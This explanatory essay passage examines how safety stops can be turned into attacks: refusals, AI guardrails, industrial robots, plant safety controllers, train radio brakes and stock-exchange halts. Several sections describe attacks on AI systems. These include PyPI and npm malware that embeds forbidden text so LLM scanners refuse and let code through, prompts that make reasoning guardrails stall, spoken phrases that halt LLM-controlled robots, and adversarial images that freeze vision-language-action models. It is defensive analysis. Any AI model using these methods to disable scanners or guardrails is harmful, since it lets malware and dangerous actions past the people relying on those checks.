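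Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, so the string no longer causes a refusal. A copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from that month no longer mentions the string. But text that the classifiers take for a real violation can still stop Claude. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, and now suggests retrying on another model as well. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that only watches for errors will miss it.

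### Malware that tries to make a scanner refuse

In June 2026, malware developers began to use refusals to hide their programs. Many companies now ask a language model to inspect unfamiliar software before they install it, because models are good at working out what deliberately confusing code does. The scanning software typically tells the model to look for malware and then gives it the contents of the file, so the file's author writes part of what the model reads.

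Socket, a security company, found malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library for Python, whose code began with a long comment aimed at AI models. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a model reads them. The comment contained fake instructions and material that models normally refuse to discuss. The code after the comment stole developers' passwords and other credentials. Zscaler dates this wave to 8 June. A week later, Cohen described a similar sample from npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript. SC Media reported that the wider campaign had affected 473 package files since the start of June, a figure that includes packages without such text.

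The trick had spread beyond that campaign by September. ESET, another security company, found it in a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that would download more malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and saw it as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

In the earlier cases, a person whose question went unanswered lost a service and usually knew it. When a malware scanner's AI model refuses to analyze a file, the check is left incomplete, and if the surrounding software treats the lack of an answer as a lack of problems, it lets the file through. The system as a whole then fails open because the model failed closed by blocking its own output. An attacker can therefore use denial of service to get malware installed.

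Cohen gave the same malicious file to several models in June. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up he tried, including the chatbot, the programming interface and an agent. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked the response when he used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the text planted to stop them.

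In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail deleted its answer, so the failure wasn't a lack of ability. Cohen concludes that the outcome depended on whether a guardrail was in place. It might be more accurate to say that it depended on whether a guardrail fired, since ChatGPT has safety filters too. Cohen warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. One file tested in one month isn't enough to show which model is the best scanner, but it does show that the same model can behave differently depending on how a company connects to it.

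Nobody seems to know whether the trick has worked against a real target. None of the reports identifies a company that installed malware because its scanner refused to read it, but security companies can only describe samples that someone has caught. If a scanner refused to read a file and let it through, the company using the scanner might never find out. It is also unclear how many companies rely on a model's verdict alone.

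Systems that use other checks besides an AI model should be fairly safe. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's assessment that the text is "not a magical bypass". Ordinary detection tools still work because they look for things like disguised code, regardless of what the comments say. The package Cohen examined supposedly contained only type definitions, which have no reason to run a program during installation. The fact that it ran one would have looked suspicious whatever the model concluded.

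### Stalling the guardrail

An attacker can also keep a guardrail from reaching a decision by giving it too much to process. ESET mentions a package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window. Zhou and colleagues developed a subtler version of this attack against guardrails that write out an analysis before deciding.

These guardrails usually follow a set procedure of listing the possible risks, assessing each one and then giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues planted text that resembled more steps of this procedure, and the guardrail carried those out too. Earlier attacks tried to distract models with puzzles, which guardrails mostly ignored because they were unrelated to safety. Those attacks made the guardrails' output at most 1.2 times as long. The new texts made it 13 to 63 times as long on eight models, including versions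 of Claude, GPT and Gemini, although the team had developed the texts on a different, open model.

The agent has to wait for the guardrail's verdict before it can act. In tests with four kinds of agent system, the attack at its worst made the guardrail take 18 to 148 times as long to respond. At the upper end, a check that normally takes two seconds would take about five minutes. If several agents share a guardrail, the others have to wait too, much as the robotaxis in San Francisco waited for a limited number of remote assistants.

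A time limit still leaves the guardrail open to exploitation. If it fails open when time runs out, an attacker can get a dangerous action past it by stalling, and if it fails closed, the attacker has achieved a denial of service. Companies can't count on better models to fix this either. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guardrails sometimes took even longer, because they followed the extra steps more faithfully.

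### Copyright filters and national censorship

People were exploiting other content filters before chatbots became common. Social media platforms compare uploaded videos with a library of copyrighted music and may mute or remove any that match. In February 2021, Vice News reported that a police officer in Beverly Hills played a song by the band Sublime on his phone while an activist livestreamed him on Instagram. The officer did not say why, but the activist suspected he wanted Instagram to cut off the stream.

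A sheriff's sergeant in Oakland was more open about it that summer. He played a Taylor Swift song while activists filmed him and told them they wouldn't be able to post the video on YouTube. They posted it anyway, and it spread widely because of the song. A copyright filter checks whether the music matches and can't detect who played it or why. But the filter doesn't act on every match, and an attacker who explains the plan on camera gives people a reason to watch the video.

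National censorship systems can cut off people who have nothing to do with the forbidden material. Some break a connection that carries a banned word or address, then keep blocking traffic between the same two computers for a while. Kevin Bock and colleagues showed in *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021) that an outsider can exploit this by sending forbidden content under a false return address, so that it appears to come from one of those computers. The censor then blocks traffic between the two, and the attacker can repeat the message whenever the block is about to expire. The victims can't fix this by changing their own filters, because the blocking system belongs to a government.

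## How can the stops of robots, plants and trains be exploited?

Factories, refineries and railways relied on automatic stops long before chatbots had filters. Fences and gates keep most strangers away from these machines, so an attacker usually needs a job at the site, access to its network, or a radio.

### How an industrial robot stops

ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition distinguishes three kinds of stop. A worker triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A protective stop happens automatically when a safety sensor trips, for instance because someone opened the gate to the robot's work area. A normal stop is for ordinary occasions, such as the end of a shift. Matthias Umbreit, who works on the robotics standards, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the normal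 stop is new and should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

The standard's second part, which covers complete robot installations, by default requires the protective stop to be more reliable than the emergency stop. Workers depend on the protective stop whenever they step into the robot's area, while the emergency stop is a backup. These reliability ratings measure only failures to stop. A sensor that stops the robot for no reason reduces output but counts as a safe failure, so an installation can meet the standard and still be easy to stop.

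Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* mentions safety scanners and light curtains as alternatives to a fence around a robot's work area, or cell. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the robot stops when anything interrupts them, whether it's an arm or a piece of cardboard.

Some robots work close to people and adjust to their distance, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stop before a person walking towards it could reach it. In simplified form, the distance it must keep is

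*S* = *h*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *b* + *m*

where *h* is the person's walking speed, *r* the time the system takes to react, *s* the time the robot takes to stop, *v* the robot's speed, *b* its braking distance, and *m* a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot, moving at 1 metre a second, needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the distance is 1.4 metres. Anyone who comes closer stops the robot, even if they never meant to touch it. A faster robot needs more room, so a more productive cell is also easier to stop.

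How long a robot stays stopped depends on who may restart it. After someone crosses a light curtain, the robot normally stays still until a worker has checked that the cell is empty and pressed a reset button outside it. After an emergency stop, someone also has to release the pressed button, and releasing it must not by itself restart the machine. With separation monitoring, the robot can usually continue once the person has moved away. The same careless step can therefore stop one cell for a few seconds and another for several minutes.

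### Who could stop a factory robot on purpose?

A person can keep a robot cell stopped by standing in the monitored area or pressing the emergency stop. An object left across a light curtain also keeps it stopped, and dirt on a scanner's window may too. Network faults can stop the robot because networked safety devices must exchange messages at regular intervals. If a message is late, the controller can't confirm, for example, that a safety gate is still closed, so it stops the robot. An attacker can therefore stop the robot without going near the cell by flooding or cutting the network.

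Security researchers have mostly studied more serious attacks. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Davide Quarta and colleagues showed that an intruder on the network could take over an ABB robot's controller, change how the arm moved and falsify what the operator saw. In 2019, the security company Alias Robotics demonstrated ransomware that locked a Universal Robots arm. Both attacks could stop production without imitating a danger, so an intruder with that much control has little reason to trigger the light curtain.

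There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately tripping an industrial robot's protective stop to disrupt a factory. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because companies have little reason to publish such cases, and a worker who breaks a light beam to get a few extra minutes of rest leaves the same trace as one who breaks it by accident. But ISO's industrial robot standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so the people who can trip a stop there are mostly employees, whom the company can identify and dismiss.

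The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". These requirements clearly cover an attack that makes a robot move unexpectedly, but they might not cover one that only stops it, because a stopped robot rarely hurts anybody.

### Spoken warnings that stop a robot

A robot that follows spoken instructions can stop because of what someone says near it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its current task, the conversation so far and a transcript presented as microphone input. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person.

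The attack added a phrase of at most five words to the transcript. The researchers used 15 phrases and didn't optimise the wording for any model. Eight were orders or pleas to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven were reports of a hazard. The most effective phrase, a direct order addressed to the robot, stopped it in 34 percent of cases, averaged over all models and defences. Reports of hazards that a camera might have shown, such as a spill or an approaching child, worked less than 5 percent of the time. Reporting a fault inside the motor worked 11 percent of the time, probably because the model couldn't check it against the picture. Without an added phrase, the undefended models stopped for no reason in less than 0.5 percent of cases.

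The team gave seven different sets of standing instructions to each of four models: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and the open model InternVL3.5-38B. The team calls all seven sets defences, but one is a baseline that tells the model to trust the audio. The table shows the results for the five most effective phrases, averaged over the four models. "Disrupted" includes stops, false alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task.

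| Instruction to the model | Stopped | Disrupted | Disrupted, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (baseline) | 68% | 72% | 45% and 96% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% | 44% and 100% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 31% | 50% | 11% and 86% |
| Become cautious, but do not stop | 24% | 53% | 25% and 100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% | 14% and 100% |
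| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% | 5% and 98% |
| Wait for several signals | 9% | 41% | 5% and 87% |

The instruction to obey only registered voices did little to stop the attack because the model reads a transcript and can't tell who is speaking. Other software would have to identify the voice first. Telling the model to distrust all audio worked much better, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazard alerts.

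### Why the stops come back as alerts and loops

The instructions changed how the models reacted to a warning more than whether they reacted. A model told not to stop still receives the warning, and it can respond by calling a person or explaining that it will ignore the alert. Each response takes a turn that the robot could have used to do its job. If the attacker keeps repeating the warning, the robot may spend most of its time responding.

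This happened most often with Qwen. When Steinberg and Gal told it to treat audio as unreliable, it stopped in only 10 percent of cases, but in another 88 percent it acknowledged the warning or raised an alert. Qwen was therefore disrupted in 98 percent of cases, but much of this wasn't caused by the attack. The rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher than without an attack, so under this instruction Qwen failed to get on with its task about two-thirds of the time even when it wasn't attacked.

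The evidence from Gemini is cleaner. As a defence, it was told to wait for several signals. It never stopped, but the attack still disrupted it in 39 percent of cases, all of which a test that counted only stops would have missed. Without an attack, it was disrupted in 4 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the instruction, so the attack accounted for at least 21 percentage points.

How the sound reached the model also mattered. Over all phrases and instructions, including the weak ones, the models stopped in 7 to 12 percent of cases when the operator's commands and any background speech shared a transcript, 5 to 14 percent when software labelled the speakers beforehand and marked the attacker as unknown, and 2 to 4 percent when the operator's commands came as text through a separate channel. Labels clearly helped only InternVL. Most of the models seem not to have given less weight to an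 unknown speaker, which is defensible, since a stranger may be the first to notice a fire.

Whether a robot stops may also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In four-turn conversations with the baseline instruction, Qwen stopped in 87 percent of the turns that contained an added phrase, compared with 28 percent of isolated decisions. Steinberg and Gal think that earlier talk about safety makes the model more likely to stop again. But Qwen also stopped in 84 percent of isolated decisions with only the five strongest phrases, so a different choice of phrases may account for some of the increase.

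### Why varied phrases work better than repeated ones

Steinberg and Gal also added two or three phrases at once and found that combining different phrases made the attack stronger, while repeating one phrase often made it weaker. They suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That makes sense for real alarms, because a smoke detector and a heat sensor are less likely to be wrong together than either is alone. But the transcript the model receives doesn't show that both warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

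But a simpler explanation is that each new phrase is another chance to find one that works. If a single phrase succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent phrases succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's results for one phrase.

| Model | One phrase | Same phrase three times | Three different phrases | Expected from three separate chances |
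|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65% | 59% | 96% | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38% | 29% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70% | 43% | 90% | 97% |

The match is close enough that the models could have produced these results without combining evidence. It is less close for two phrases, where Gemini stopped in 78 percent of cases instead of the expected 93.

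Two other results support the researchers' explanation. An order to stop combined with a hazard report worked slightly better than two orders, 31 percent against 28, even though hazard reports are much weaker alone. The models' written reasoning also mentioned several kinds of signal in 63 percent of stops when the phrases differed, compared with 46 percent when they didn't. Both explanations may be partly right. According to the paper's summary, two different phrases are two to four times as effective as a repeated one, but in these results the ratio ranges from about 1.0 to 2.0, and with three phrases it reaches at most 2.7.

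In Qwen at least, the weakness seems to come from a general habit of following instructions rather than from the kind of safety training that makes chatbots refuse harmless questions. The team tested a version of Qwen with much of its safety training removed, and it stopped in 14.5 percent of cases, against 13.8 percent for the original. With that training removed, the robot also stalled or raised alerts in most cases without any attack.

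Steinberg and Gal inserted text where a speech recogniser would have put it, rather than playing sound to a physical robot, so their tests didn't include background noise or transcription errors. They acknowledge that a person who can hide a loudspeaker near one robot can also unplug the robot or stand in its way. The attack would be more useful to someone who had broken into an online speech-recognition service shared by many robots, who could then stop them all remotely.

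### Freezing a robot with an altered picture

Other robots use vision-language-action models, which turn a camera picture and an instruction directly into movements. The model produces a sequence of symbols that stand for small movements, and one symbol means the sequence is over or the robot should do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered pictures slightly so that the model would choose this symbol whatever the user asked for.

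The attacker doesn't know in advance what instruction the robot will receive, and a picture that freezes it when someone asks for a carrot might fail when they ask for a cup. The researchers' program therefore alternates between rewording a set of sample instructions to make them as resistant to freezing as possible and adjusting the picture until it freezes the model despite the new wording. A picture that works against the most resistant wordings has a good chance of working against instructions that weren't used to create it.

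The altered pictures froze OpenVLA in 95 percent of tests, SpatialVLA in 73 percent and π0 in 60 percent, an average of 76 percent. Pictures optimised for a single instruction froze them in only 17, 20 and 3 percent, respectively. Wang and colleagues point out that freezing the arm also helps to keep the attack going, because movement may change the camera's view and spoil the altered picture. People may also think a motionless robot has finished its task or is on standby.

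These figures come from standard simulated tasks, and the attacker needed all of the model's parameters and control over the picture it received, which is much more than an attack by loudspeaker requires. The robot freezes because doing nothing is one of its ordinary options. The picture contains nothing that looks dangerous, so the attack doesn't exploit caution, and stricter rules about when to believe a warning wouldn't help.

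### Robots that strangers can block

Delivery robots are outside the scope of ISO 10218 because they work among the public. News reports describe people kicking them, tipping them over and climbing onto them, but there seems to be no reliable count of how often people block them on purpose.

In the best study of this behaviour, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and colleagues observed a social robot moving around a shopping mall in Osaka. Some children kept stepping into its path, and a few hit it. The researchers reduced the abuse by programming the robot to estimate when it was likely, partly from whether adults were nearby, and to head towards an adult before the children surrounded it. This worked because the children behaved better near adults, so it would be little use against adults who block a delivery robot. Adults can also pick up a small robot,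 so its weight matters more than its stopping rule.

### The malware that shut down a plant by mistake

Chemical plants have safety controllers that act like a protective stop on a much larger scale. They monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature separately from the computers that run the process, and shut the process down if those conditions become dangerous. In 2017, intruders gained access to the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware now called Triton that could rewrite the controllers' instructions.

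The plant shut down in June and again in August. The first shutdown looked like an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. Investigators found the malware after the second shutdown. FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, explained the shutdown in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). Each controller had several processors that checked one another. When their programs no longer matched, the controller's instructions were no longer reliable, so it entered its safe state and the process stopped.

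FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had not meant to cause the shutdown. They already had access to the system that ran the process and could have used it to stop the plant with far less effort. Instead, they repeatedly tried to get working code onto the safety controllers, which makes more sense if they wanted to be able to disable the protection and later cause physical damage. The argument is persuasive, but it infers a plan from actions the intruders never completed. In 2022, the United States unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, accusing him of taking part in the attack and causing both shutdowns.

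The halt exposed the intruders before they could use what they had built. Exposure after a halt wouldn't defeat an attacker who wants only to stop a plant, and such an attacker could do deliberately what this group apparently did by accident. A halt also doesn't expose anybody if the staff treat it as a routine fault, as they did in June, when the intruders gained about two more months.

### Stop commands that anyone can send to a train

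Polish railways have an emergency radio signal called radio-stop, which makes trains within range brake automatically. It lets a driver or dispatcher who notices a danger stop all nearby trains without working out which ones are at risk. The older analogue system can't check who sent the signal, so anybody who can imitate it can stop trains.

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone used the stop signal to halt about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. The Polish Press Agency reported that the signals came with recordings of the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. Services resumed within hours, and the railway said passengers had not been in danger. More incidents followed elsewhere in the country that weekend, and police arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a police officer.

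The senders transmitted a genuine stop command without authority. They didn't have to break into anything, though many headlines called this hacking. The recordings suggested Russian involvement, but anyone can play a recording, and the arrests don't establish who was responsible for the earlier incident near Szczecin. WIRED reported at the time that Poland planned to move almost entirely to a digital radio system with authentication by 2025. It is unclear how much of the network still used the old signal after that.

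American trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car sends information to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear when the locomotive sends a command, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about this radio link in July 2025 and revised it in September. According to the revision, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an attacker could send false brake commands because the link's authentication is too weak.

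CISA warns that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, so stopping on command isn't necessarily the safe outcome. The agency knew of no attacks that had used the flaw, and says that nobody can exploit it over the internet. An attacker would have to be within radio range of the train, which makes it hard to stop many trains in different places at once.

The flaw affects every version of the protocol, and CISA lists equipment from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. Siemens says it plans no software fix because the problem lies in the shared protocol rather than in its own product. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and a new protocol. CISA gives no completion date, but press reports in 2025 gave 2027 as the deployment target. According to a SecurityWeek headline, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. Replacement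 is slow partly because locomotives and rear devices from different manufacturers have to work together, so a company can't change only its own equipment.

### Workers who disable the protection

People who work with a machine every day may dislike its stops because they take time. Suppose a machine jams 15 times in a shift, and opening the gate, waiting for the machine to stop and resetting it adds two minutes to each repair. The worker loses half an hour. Bridging the gate switch saves that time, but the machine can then move while the worker is reaching into it.

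By a widely quoted estimate, about 37 percent of protective devices on machines in Germany have been defeated in this way. The figure comes from a survey reported in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The German accident insurers did not count devices but asked 940 people connected with metalworking companies to estimate the share that workers had defeated, temporarily or permanently. The average answer was just under 37 percent, though the companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents the 37 percent figure as something a study had shown.

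The insurers also examined about 200 machines on which someone had defeated a device. This sample can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, but it helps explain why people do it. Workers had defeated the protection for automatic operation on 100 of the machines, and 60 of those offered no safe way to do necessary manual work, so following the rules could mean not getting the job done. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a scale of one to six, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2. In the larger survey, 43 percent of the reasons people gave concerned saving time, pressure to work faster or raising production.

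Apfeld and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the protective devices workers defeated for a particular task stayed defeated during automatic operation, although most would have been quick to restore. A temporary workaround for an inconvenient stop can therefore leave everyone who later uses the machine without that protection.

DGUV's newer survey, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers defeat protection on 27 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. This doesn't show a fall from 37 percent, because the new survey asked about machines instead of devices and covered more industries. It also recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so those interested in the problem may have been more likely to answer. Still, 57 percent thought the practice had become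 less common over the previous decade, and 19 percent thought it had increased.

Finding and clearing faults was the most common occasion for defeating protective devices, named by 63 percent of respondents. Just over half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the practice. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports that defeated devices and resulting accidents were more frequent where superiors tolerated it. This correlation doesn't prove that tolerance is the cause, since a badly designed machine could lead both workers and managers to accept a shortcut. But it suggests that companies often share in the decision to disable protection.

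In the DGUV survey, 45 percent of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeat movable guards, such as gates with a switch. Only 15 percent said this of light barriers, pressure mats and similar devices, which people find less of a nuisance. A light barrier may be easier for a passer-by to trip than a closed gate, but workers seem more willing to leave it on.

Neither survey covered deliberate false stops, but an attacker who repeatedly triggers a protective stop gives workers the same reason to disable it as a badly placed gate does, and the workers may not know that the faults are deliberate. If they bridge the sensor to keep production going, the attacker can no longer stop the machine, but the sensor also no longer protects the next person who reaches into it.

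## Can someone force a stock exchange to halt trading?

A stock exchange halts trading to keep investors from selling in a panic or dealing without news that others have already seen, much as a factory stops its machines to keep workers from getting hurt. In August 2020, attackers stopped New Zealand's stock market on four days in a row without touching its trading system.

### What makes an exchange stop

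A trading halt is a pause in trading of one security or a whole market, triggered by a rule or by the exchange's decision. The best-known rule is the market circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. The United States adopted one after Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones share index fell more than 20 percent in a day. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen explains that regulators wanted to "let everybody take a deep breath" and gather information.

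The current US circuit breaker measures how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the thresholds that trigger a halt.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
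| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Individual stocks have a separate mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down. It prevents trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. Smaller and cheaper stocks have wider bands.

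Because the band follows the price, it catches sudden jumps but not slow slides. A stock that lost 1 percent every five minutes would never reach the edge of its band, though an index falling at the same pace would trip the market-wide breaker in a little over half an hour.

On 24 August 2015, a day of steep falls, US exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times, affecting 471 of them. The exchanges have since adjusted the rules, and the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, from the committee that oversees the mechanism, found no need to recalibrate the price bands. Overnight trading may test the mechanism harder, because fewer people trade at night and a smaller order could push a price to its limit. New overnight hours are due to start on 6 December 2026, and the LULD Plan's members have proposed price limits for them, which would at first be modelled on those that some private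 trading venues already use.

An exchange can also decide to halt trading itself. According to the SEC's *Trading Halts and Delays*, the most common regulatory reason is that a company has important news pending, and the halt gives investors time to assess it. When a stock's main exchange orders such a halt, the other US markets follow. Trading also stops when an exchange's equipment fails. A hardware fault stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for all of 1 October 2020 because the backup did not take over.

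To trip a price-based breaker, somebody has to move prices, which normally means trading. A halt over missing information doesn't require a single trade.

### How attackers stopped New Zealand's stock market

On the afternoon of 25 August 2020, a flood of internet traffic from abroad overwhelmed the network connection of NZX, the company that runs New Zealand's stock exchange. This was a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send traffic to the same target at once. NZX's *Connectivity Issue* (2020), a memo to market participants, lists its websites and its Market Announcement Platform among the systems affected. Listed companies use that platform to publish their news. NZX halted trading even though, according to the NZ Herald, the attackers did not target the trading platform.

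NZX halted trading because New Zealand requires listed companies to disclose important news promptly and requires the exchange to make that news available. With the website down, some investors might have traded without knowing what others knew. RNZ's *NZX reopens after fourth outage* (2020) describes the concern as an "uninformed market".

The attacks continued all week.

| Day | Main market halted | Trading resumed |
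|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 25 August | About 3:57 p.m. | Next morning |
| Wednesday 26 August | About 11:24 a.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Thursday 27 August | About 11:10 a.m. | Not that day |
| Friday 28 August | Before trading began | About 1 p.m. |

Wednesday's times come from a second NZX memo, also titled *Connectivity Issue* (2020). On Thursday, NZX (2020) announced that it would keep the share and debt markets shut while it dealt with the attack, and it also closed its derivatives market. On Friday, it extended the period before the opening, when investors can enter orders but not trade, and then moved straight to a halt at about 10:32 a.m., according to Mondo Visione's *Connectivity NZX* (2020). The debt market had already stopped at 9:58.

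The main market normally traded from 10 a.m. to 4:45 p.m., so it lost roughly 13 of 27 hours over the four days. Brad Gordon, a financial adviser, told RNZ that the attacks had come in the middle of company reporting season. Some large orders, which computers spread over a whole day, were unfinished when trading stopped, and clients had to hold positions overnight that they had expected to sell. But there was little sign of panic. When trading resumed on Friday, the main share index was down about 0.4 percent and still close to its record high.

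The motive was probably extortion. RNZ cited a report that groups calling themselves Armada Collective and Fancy Bear were sending ransom letters to companies in finance, travel and online retail. NZX would not say whether it had received one. The attackers may not have expected to cause a halt on Tuesday, but by Wednesday they could have learned from the news that flooding the website would halt trading.

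### Why later attacks did not stop trading

Over the weekend, NZX agreed on a fallback with the regulator, the Financial Markets Authority (FMA). Companies could now release announcements, and investors could read them, even if the exchange's website went offline (NZX, *Markets to open this morning under new arrangements*, 2020).

NZX's website went down several times in the first hour of trading on Monday, but trading continued, according to RNZ's *NZX interrupted but trading continues after last week's cyber attacks*. Mondo Visione's *NZX Website Still Down But Trading Continues Uninterrupted* (2020) reported that the site was down again on Tuesday. Another apparent attack took it offline on 15 September without affecting the market, according to RNZ's *NZX website down again, trading unaffected* (2020). NZX launched a plain backup site with the 200 most recent announcements, and the investment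 app Sharesies shared announcements with customers through a Google Drive folder.

Two reviews followed. NZX hired the security company InPhySec for the first and published a summary that December (NZX, 2020). InPhySec called the attacks unprecedented in New Zealand and more severe than anyone could reasonably have forecast. It also found that NZX had halted trading because the exchange treated its website as part of its most critical group of systems, and that the attacks forced no more halts once the fallback was in place.

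The FMA was much harsher in January 2021. It considered such an attack foreseeable, and *Regulator slams NZX DDoS failure* (Wright, 2021) quotes its conclusion that adequate crisis planning would have made the halts unnecessary. NZX's own risk register included an attack on its website but ranked it below many other risks. The FMA knew of no other exchange disrupted as often or for as long by such problems. FST Media reports that the regulator compared NZX's internal IT to that of a small or medium-sized company.

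The FMA's argument is stronger. The attacks may well have been exceptionally large, but NZX could keep the market open without stopping them if it had another place to publish announcements. It arranged one between a Friday and a Monday, and could have done so a year earlier.

NZX accepted that it had breached its obligations "in certain respects" (NZX (2021)), but not that closing the market was itself a breach of its duty to run a fair, orderly and transparent one. According to iTnews' *Watchdog rips into NZX for repeated tech fails*, the company argued that a closed market is not unfair, disorderly or opaque. Smith objects to similar reasoning about robotaxis, which treats a system as safe simply because it has stopped. A closed market treats everyone alike, but investors who need to sell cannot do so. The FMA (2022) later found that NZX had carried out its repair plan and was meeting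 its obligations.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt the market may rush to trade first, and their orders can push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Because of it, an attacker might have to push the market only part of the way to the threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang sets out the assumptions. The market has one stock, which pays a dividend at the end of the day, and one riskless bond. Two groups of investors see the same news but disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. One group judges this correctly, while the other becomes too hopeful after good news and too gloomy after bad. The stock market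 closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − *α*)*S*₀, where *S*₀ is the opening price and *α* is the permitted fall.

The more optimistic investors borrow money to hold extra stock. Suppose one of them has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 worth. A fall of 25 percent would wipe her out. While the market is open, she can sell some of her stock as the price falls, but she can't sell during a halt, so she has to pay off the debt before it starts. The pessimists have to buy the stock that she and others like her are selling, and they will do so only at a price they consider fair.

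Investors know this, so the optimists begin selling before the price reaches the threshold. The breaker lowers the price and makes it more volatile, and the volatility makes a halt more likely. The draft finds that volatility rises most when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth. In that case the price normally reflects the optimists' views, so it has further to fall when the pessimists' view determines it instead.

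The circuit breaker has almost no effect on the chance of reaching its threshold when the price is far away. The effect usually grows as the price gets closer, then disappears just before the threshold, when the price would almost certainly have reached it anyway. An attacker could therefore use the magnet effect to push an already falling price to the threshold, but not to start a fall on a quiet day.

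Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. Because halts are rare, they measured how the market behaved at different distances from the next threshold. As the threshold came closer, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold. This is decent evidence, but markets tend to become more volatile after large falls even without a breaker, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern the breaker caused.

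The draft concluded that a breaker makes investors worse off because it prevents them from sharing risk. The 2024 version is less negative. Closing the market hurts investors if they mainly trade to pass risk to those more willing to bear it, but it may protect them from their own bets if they mainly trade on mistaken beliefs. Real markets contain both kinds of trading, and the model can't determine how much there is of each. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) makes the case for breakers by comparing a falling market to a bank run. People sell mainly because they expect others to sell, and a halt can interrupt that.

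Other evidence on the magnet effect is "inconsistent and mixed", according to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020). Most studies cover single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are so rare. Many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last minutes before a price reached its limit.

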